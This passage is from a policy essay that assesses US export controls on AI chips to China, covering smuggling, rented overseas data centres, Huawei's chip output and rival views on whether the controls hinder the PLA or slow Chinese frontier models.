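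In August, after Kimi K3 appeared, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The November rule now requires licences for most large rentals of this kind, and the forecast of 2.8 million predates it. The rule soon had an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. They also note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

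Rented data centres probably help the PLA least directly, because putting secret targeting data on a foreign server that an American supplier might inspect would be reckless. But a commercial laboratory can train a model in Malaysia and publish the weights, which the PLA can then download. The rule on rented chips therefore affects the PLA mostly through the quality of future Chinese models, unless the PLA or a contractor rents chips for work that isn't secret.

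### Huawei's chips

Chinese factories are the only source of advanced chips that American customs officers and companies that rent out chips can't cut off. But according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

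Using more chips can make up for some of that. If the 1.9 million Huawei chips in Harithas's projection each had between an eighth and a fifth of the computing power of a leading Nvidia chip, together they would equal about 240,000 to 380,000 Nvidia chips. In theory, that would be enough for a large training cluster. But Huawei would have to link far more chips and supply them with more electricity, and developers would have to adapt their software.

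China's capacity to make better chips depends largely on the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Chinese manufacturers use older machines and build up fine patterns through several exposures, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, did in 2022 to make 7-nanometre-class chips. The extra steps take time and make defects more likely. Harithas reports that Huawei is testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and hopes to use it for volume production in 2027. That date is a target, since a prototype is still a long way from reliable factory production.

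Chinese chips help the PLA because many of its procurement requests already specify domestic technology, and weak chips are good enough for narrow systems and for running moderately large models. Frontier developers need far more chips, so Rhodium Group's estimate of the compute gap in 2030 varies widely between the two production forecasts. Controls on chipmaking equipment act slowly because factories keep using the machines they already have, but they are the only American controls that limit Chinese chip production itself.

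## How each view judges whether the controls have met their purpose

Analysts who accept the same estimates of smuggled chips, rented data centres and Huawei's output can still disagree about whether the controls have worked, because they measure success differently. Some judge the controls by what the PLA can field, and some by the compute gap. Others think the answer depends on how soon much more powerful AI arrives, or on what the United States does with the time it gains.

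### Weapons that run on old chips

As soon as Washington announced the controls, several military analysts expected them to have little effect on the PLA. In October 2022 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared the new limits on Chinese chip factories with the chips used in weapons. The limits covered logic chips with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller. The central processor of the American F-35 stealth fighter was roughly as fast as an Intel consumer processor from 2004, which had 90-nanometre features. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, said weapons take so long to develop that their designers prefer stable, older chips. He added that Western arms embargoes had forced China to make its own chips decades ago.

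Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, made the same point a year later in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*. He said the PLA's active weapons ran mostly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips and didn't need Nvidia's A100 or H100. Andrei Chang of the magazine Kanwa Asian Defence expected no effect on PLA equipment for two or three years, partly because China had stockpiled chips and tools. That period is now over, and the procurement studies of 2026 describe friction and shortages but don't identify a weapon that the controls delayed.

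The comparison with the F-35 leaves out planning, logistics and weapons simulation on large computers, which were most of what worried American officials in 2022. Zhou accepted that the PLA also needed supercomputers and large language models, but he thought China had made its own substitutes, much as Huawei had with the Kirin 9000s, a 7-nanometre phone chip. That was optimistic, since Huawei's data-centre chips still trail Nvidia's three years later. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the newspaper that the 2023 rule would affect any military work that was "computing intensive".

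Washington tightened the controls again in December 2024. Jennifer Kavanagh, the director of military analysis at a think tank that favours military restraint, said the new rules would not stop technologies on track for 2027, according to Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024). American intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready for a Taiwan operation by that year. Kavanagh thought the rules' main target was "probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035". If she is right, what the PLA has in 2027 is a poor test of the 2024 rules. But the rules give little protection to officials who mainly fear a war over Taiwan in the next year or two.

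### Huang's claim that the PLA doesn't need Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, goes further than these analysts. In July 2025 he told CNN that Washington didn't have to worry about the Chinese military using American chips because "they simply can't rely on it", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). Butts, in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*, reports that Huang argued Washington could limit the supply at any time and China already had plenty of computing capacity. Nvidia repeated the claim in January 2026, saying in a statement carried in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

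Nvidia would earn more if Washington accepted this argument about supply, but the argument is still reasonable, and many PLA requests do specify domestic technology. Other requests name Nvidia chips, however, and some military-linked buyers have obtained them. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical, a blacklisted university that does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, bought only two H200s in October, but it also rented computing power through five contracts.

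Some details make the purchases look less worrying, and others more. The two H200s went to the university's management school, which is unlikely to design missiles. But its cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months, to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Running at a third of their peak speed, those sixteen chips could perform about 10^23 operations in that time. That is a thousandth of the 10^26 operations a frontier developer might use, but about 17 times what a developer would need to train a mid-sized model on all 16 million Claude exchanges that Anthropic linked to Chinese companies in February.

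These records contradict the claim that military-linked buyers will avoid American chips. They don't refute the claim that the PLA could manage without them, because a buyer may choose Nvidia for convenience. Huang may also know less about where his chips go than his confidence suggests. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him on 1 December 2026 about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. They wrote in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he did not recall or know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made. Investigators had not established that Megaspeed diverted any chips, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

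Huang's argument about supply also fails for finished models. A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek doesn't need further deliveries from Nvidia, because DeepSeek has already trained the model. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes documents showing that Nvidia gave technical support for a DeepSeek model that the PLA later used. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner. Nvidia's chips could therefore help a military customer without Nvidia knowing about it.

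### Rules without a target

Huang's other complaint has more support from people with no commercial interest in the outcome. "The goals of the export controls are not being achieved," he told CNN, according to Fortune (2025), adding that governments had to state such goals clearly and test them over time. Gupta and Reddie, Berkeley researchers who think compute is a poor measure of danger, also say the US government has no "testable target condition" for what the rules should stop.

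Gupta and Reddie describe objective drift in the controls. The government fears certain harms, such as cyberattacks or better weapons, but writes its rules around chips and computing operations because inspectors can count them. Over time, officials start to treat the numerical limits as the goal. When industry objects to a threshold, the argument turns to sales and diplomacy, and nobody has to show whether the feared harm has become more or less likely. Gupta and Reddie cite the withdrawal of the 2025 diffusion framework, which the Commerce Department justified by the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. A few months later, the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue.

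They would replace compute thresholds as the main test with continuous trials of what AI systems can do. A trial might measure how well a system recognises targets when its camera is damaged, or how long it takes to write a working exploit, on several kinds of hardware. If a cluster of mid-range processors turned out to be enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds.

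That would give officials a clearer idea of what to prevent, but it might not give them anything to control. An ordinary graphics processor can train a vehicle recogniser in about a day. If a trial proved the recogniser dangerous, the government would have to restrict gaming cards or accept that chip rules can't help. Defenders of the present controls can reply that they only want to limit the training and running of very large models, and that compute is a good measure of this even though it is a poor measure of danger in general.

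### Success as a compute gap

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Washington designed the controls to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress at the frontier, not to stop it. By that standard, good Chinese models don't prove that the controls have failed if the models arrive later, cost more to run or reach fewer users. FDD's best evidence is that Chinese technology founders have said the controls hold them back more than any shortage of money or engineers. FDD is much less convincing when it lists target recognition among the military uses that a lack of compute slows.

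People who judge the controls by the compute gap see Washington's own loosening of them as the main failure. Jake Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision to sell H200s was "nuts" and that America was "literally handing away our advantage". Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group estimates that the American compute advantage in 2027 would be 12 to 1 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 under a looser policy.

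Direct sales have so far had less effect than either side expected. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July 2026. Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the H200s it had American licences to sell. The licences could still matter a great deal if Beijing eased its restrictions, since the January rule allows sales of up to half the American volume. But up to the summer of 2026, smuggling and rented data centres narrowed the gap far more than direct sales did.

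FDD argues that a black market "proves that export controls bite". It says smugglers deliver in small, irregular batches and charge large markups, so a laboratory can't build a big, uniform cluster from their goods. Some later evidence doesn't fit this argument. Tian (2026) reports in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* that, according to American prosecutors, one group sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 10,000 chips. The group allegedly showed auditors a warehouse of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the labels.

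Rental prices don't suggest a severe shortage either. One of the cybersecurity school's contracts cost 441,700 yuan. If the school could use all eight chips around the clock for seven months, it paid about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour. Another announcement that Baptista found offered H800s, an older restricted chip, at 10 yuan an hour. These are only two prices, and a subsidy could explain them, but if the controls had made such chips really scarce in China, tenants would probably pay more.

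Critics also doubt that the compute gap is the right measure. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls alone will largely fail to slow China because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. Its example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. FDD cites DeepSeek as evidence for the controls, because the company relied on older Nvidia chips or on rented ones abroad. Both descriptions can be accurate, and American developers can also apply better methods to the many more chips they have.

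Huang objects on commercial grounds that the controls create a rival. In remarks prepared for the House committees on 1 December 2026, he said they could leave Huawei with a protected home market to grow in, and compared this to America's loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he described Huawei as "flourishing in our absence". His claim that China has all the chips it needs is hard to reconcile with his May 2025 estimate that its AI market was worth $50 billion, because a country with enough chips would not have so much left to buy.

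China also began protecting its chipmakers long before 2022. FDD dates China's national chip fund to 2014 and its self-sufficiency targets to 2015. Bresnick, the CSET researcher, reports that Beijing recently told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. An American company allowed to sell freely would still face that rule. He adds that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equivalent to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The controls may still help Huawei by sending it customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but lifting the controls would not make Beijing stop supporting Huawei.

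### When the answer depends on timelines

Sullivan's own later writing makes the value of controls depend on how AI develops. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two possible answers to each question produce eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, they judge export controls as follows:

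| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reaches superintelligence** | Tighten them to the limits of enforceability | Useful for buying time, but useless if China has its own supply of compute |
| **Progress levels off** | Valuable, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI elsewhere | Less benefit, and harmful in extreme cases |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly it would do in the others. They also want officials to know which policies are reversible. That favours caution about sales, because Washington can lift a ban next year but can't recall a chip already in a Chinese data centre. Huang would answer that losing a market may also be irreversible.

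*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (26 February 2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used the same framework to defend the loosening. It quotes Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, who thinks Washington really imposed the 2022 controls because the National Security Council had decided that AI would improve through better chips. If Miller is right, frontier models mattered more to the first rule than its text suggests. The commentary then argues that the strategy had lost its basis because larger models were bringing only modest gains, the leading ones had become hard to tell apart, and further progress would come from useful applications. In its view, a blockade made sense if superintelligence was a few years away, but otherwise it would only shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest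 chip market.

The rest of 2026 contradicted the premise that progress had levelled off. Mythos Preview was a large advance in cyber operations, and METR's estimate suggests that AI progress at Anthropic then sped up sharply. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but the claim that AI has stalled can no longer justify H200 sales.

Brookings gave other reasons that don't depend on a plateau. It argued that controls cost American suppliers money and leave room for Chinese chips, and that they have not worked very well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba built popular, highly capable models in spite of them and Zhipu built one on Huawei chips. Both points deserve some weight, but the first is weaker than it was in February, because Nvidia then got its licences and Beijing limited what it could sell. Zhipu's model is good evidence that a Chinese company can train a strong model on domestic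 chips, but it doesn't show how many such models China could train and run at once. Being wrong also does more harm when progress is fast. A government might trade a few months of lead for a large market if those months were worth little, but refuse if models were improving quickly.

It is less clear whether catching up is easy or hard. Chinese developers have stayed within four to nine months of the American frontier, partly through distillation, which would fit the right-hand column of the table. But the newest results suggest that the gap has grown. The answer also depends on Washington's decisions, as Sullivan and Feldman note, because tighter controls make catching up harder. If officials loosen the controls because they expect China to catch up anyway, they make it easier for China to do so.

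### Delay without prevention

Bresnick supports the controls even though he accepts much of the argument that they miss military AI. He writes that many uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips, so stricter controls would not endanger China's military AI plans "across the board". But the PLA's language models come from companies such as DeepSeek, which trains on American hardware, so a chip shortage that slows those companies also slows the PLA.

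McFaul and Bresnick add that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's best models, so the PLA would have no secret frontier laboratory to fall back on. The military wants commercial models for more than translation and cyber operations. One request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The best reply is that delaying a model doesn't always delay the military system that uses it. Suppose the PLA wants a planning tool that needs both a good model and a network connecting its sensors. The model would be ready in month 6 without controls and in month 14 with them. If the network takes until month 18, the tool enters service then either way, and the controls have achieved nothing. If the network is ready in month 8, the controls delay the tool from month 8 to month 14. Bresnick's argument is therefore strongest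 for uses where the model is the missing part, such as cyber operations, and weakest where the PLA is short of data or trained officers. It also applies only to future models, not to those the PLA has already downloaded.

Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", so their success depends partly on how the Pentagon uses that time. He wants American forces to protect themselves against Chinese AI-enabled surveillance, prepare for enemies who feed false data to decision-support systems, and experiment with AI so they can adopt it quickly. If the Pentagon does none of this, the delay leaves it no better prepared for Chinese systems when they arrive. By this standard the American record is mixed, since the US military expanded Maven quickly but missed its deadline for cheap drones.

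### The verdicts and the official aims

The table shows how each view would judge the controls against the three official aims. Some entries are inferences, because few of these writers discuss all three.

| View | Deny the PLA the systems it wants now | Slow China's frontier models | Keep a lead until transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls miss military AI | Largely failed, since weapons and small models don't need the chips | Possibly met, but a poor substitute for security | Not the right test |
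| They work through the compute gap | Partly met, through higher costs and unreliable supply | Met while the gap stays wide, and at risk from loosening | Possible only if the gap lasts |
| It depends on timelines | Little bearing on the verdict | Worth most if catching up is hard | Vital if superintelligence is near, much less so if progress stalls |
| They delay without preventing | Partly met for language models, hardly at all for computer vision | Met for a time | Not claimed |

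Much of the public argument compares claims about different things. When Huang says the PLA has enough chips, he is talking about military supply, and when Amodei says the United States shouldn't sell any, he is mostly thinking about future models. A reader could fully accept Huang's claim and still agree with Amodei.

### Nobody can see the PLA without the controls

The effect of the controls is a difference:

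effect = PLA capability without controls − PLA capability with controls.

Nobody can observe what AI capabilities the PLA would have without the controls, and outsiders see only a small part of what it has now. Comparing the PLA before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because ChatGPT appeared soon after the first rule and changed what armed forces everywhere wanted to buy.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models, which has averaged seven months since 2023, has the same problem. If the gap would have been three months without the controls, they added four. But a shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to find efficient methods. If, with plentiful chips, they would have neglected efficiency and been nine months behind, the controls narrowed the gap by two months. A seven-month gap is consistent with both cases, though the first is more plausible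 given what Chinese founders say about their lack of chips.

Secrecy makes the military side even harder to judge. Procurement documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips, and the university records that Baptista reviewed contain little about where the processors came from or where the rented servers were. Even if the PLA's public requests for Nvidia chips fell by half next year, the cause would be unclear. The controls might have discouraged the PLA from seeking the chips, or it might have switched to Huawei or stopped publishing its requests.

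Nobody can measure the value of a lead kept for transformative AI until that AI arrives. Until then, people will value the controls differently depending on how likely they think its arrival is. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 should value a lead at that date ten times as highly as someone who gives it 5 percent, if they agree on everything else. The outcome may not settle the disagreement either. If the United States develops transformative AI first, it might have done so without the controls. If the technology never arrives, the controls may still have been a reasonable precaution.

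### Could any of these views be shown wrong?

Procurement records have already refuted the bolder version of Huang's claim, that military-linked buyers would stay away from American chips. The other version, that the PLA doesn't *need* them, would be wrong if the PLA had to cancel or weaken an important system for lack of Nvidia hardware, but the PLA would probably keep that secret. Kavanagh's forecast that the December 2024 rules would not stop systems due in 2027 is easier to check, since many of those systems will appear in parades, exercises and satellite pictures. But their arrival would not show whether they work as well as they would have with better chips.

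FDD's position is hard to test as it stands because it counts both the absence and the presence of smuggling as evidence that the controls work. Its defenders could make it testable by saying how many smuggled chips, or how low a price, would count as failure. If SemiAnalysis is right about the scale of smuggling, far more chips have got past the controls than "small, irregular batches". If a Chinese laboratory kept level with the American frontier for several years on a tenth of the compute, without copying, that would refute the idea that the compute gap decides the contest.

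Brookings stated that AI progress had levelled off, a testable claim that proved wrong within months. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds cover every combination of answers, and they don't say which world they expect, so events can't prove them wrong in the same way. Anyone who uses their framework has to state an assumption that evidence can contradict, but the framework itself doesn't predict whether the controls will work.

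Bresnick's claim about how the controls hurt the PLA would be wrong if the PLA stopped using commercial models or if Chinese companies could train equally good ones without American chips. But he doesn't say how long the delay is, and his description would fit either one month or three years. The Pentagon might field a new kind of drone in three years, but it could do little more than update its software in one month.
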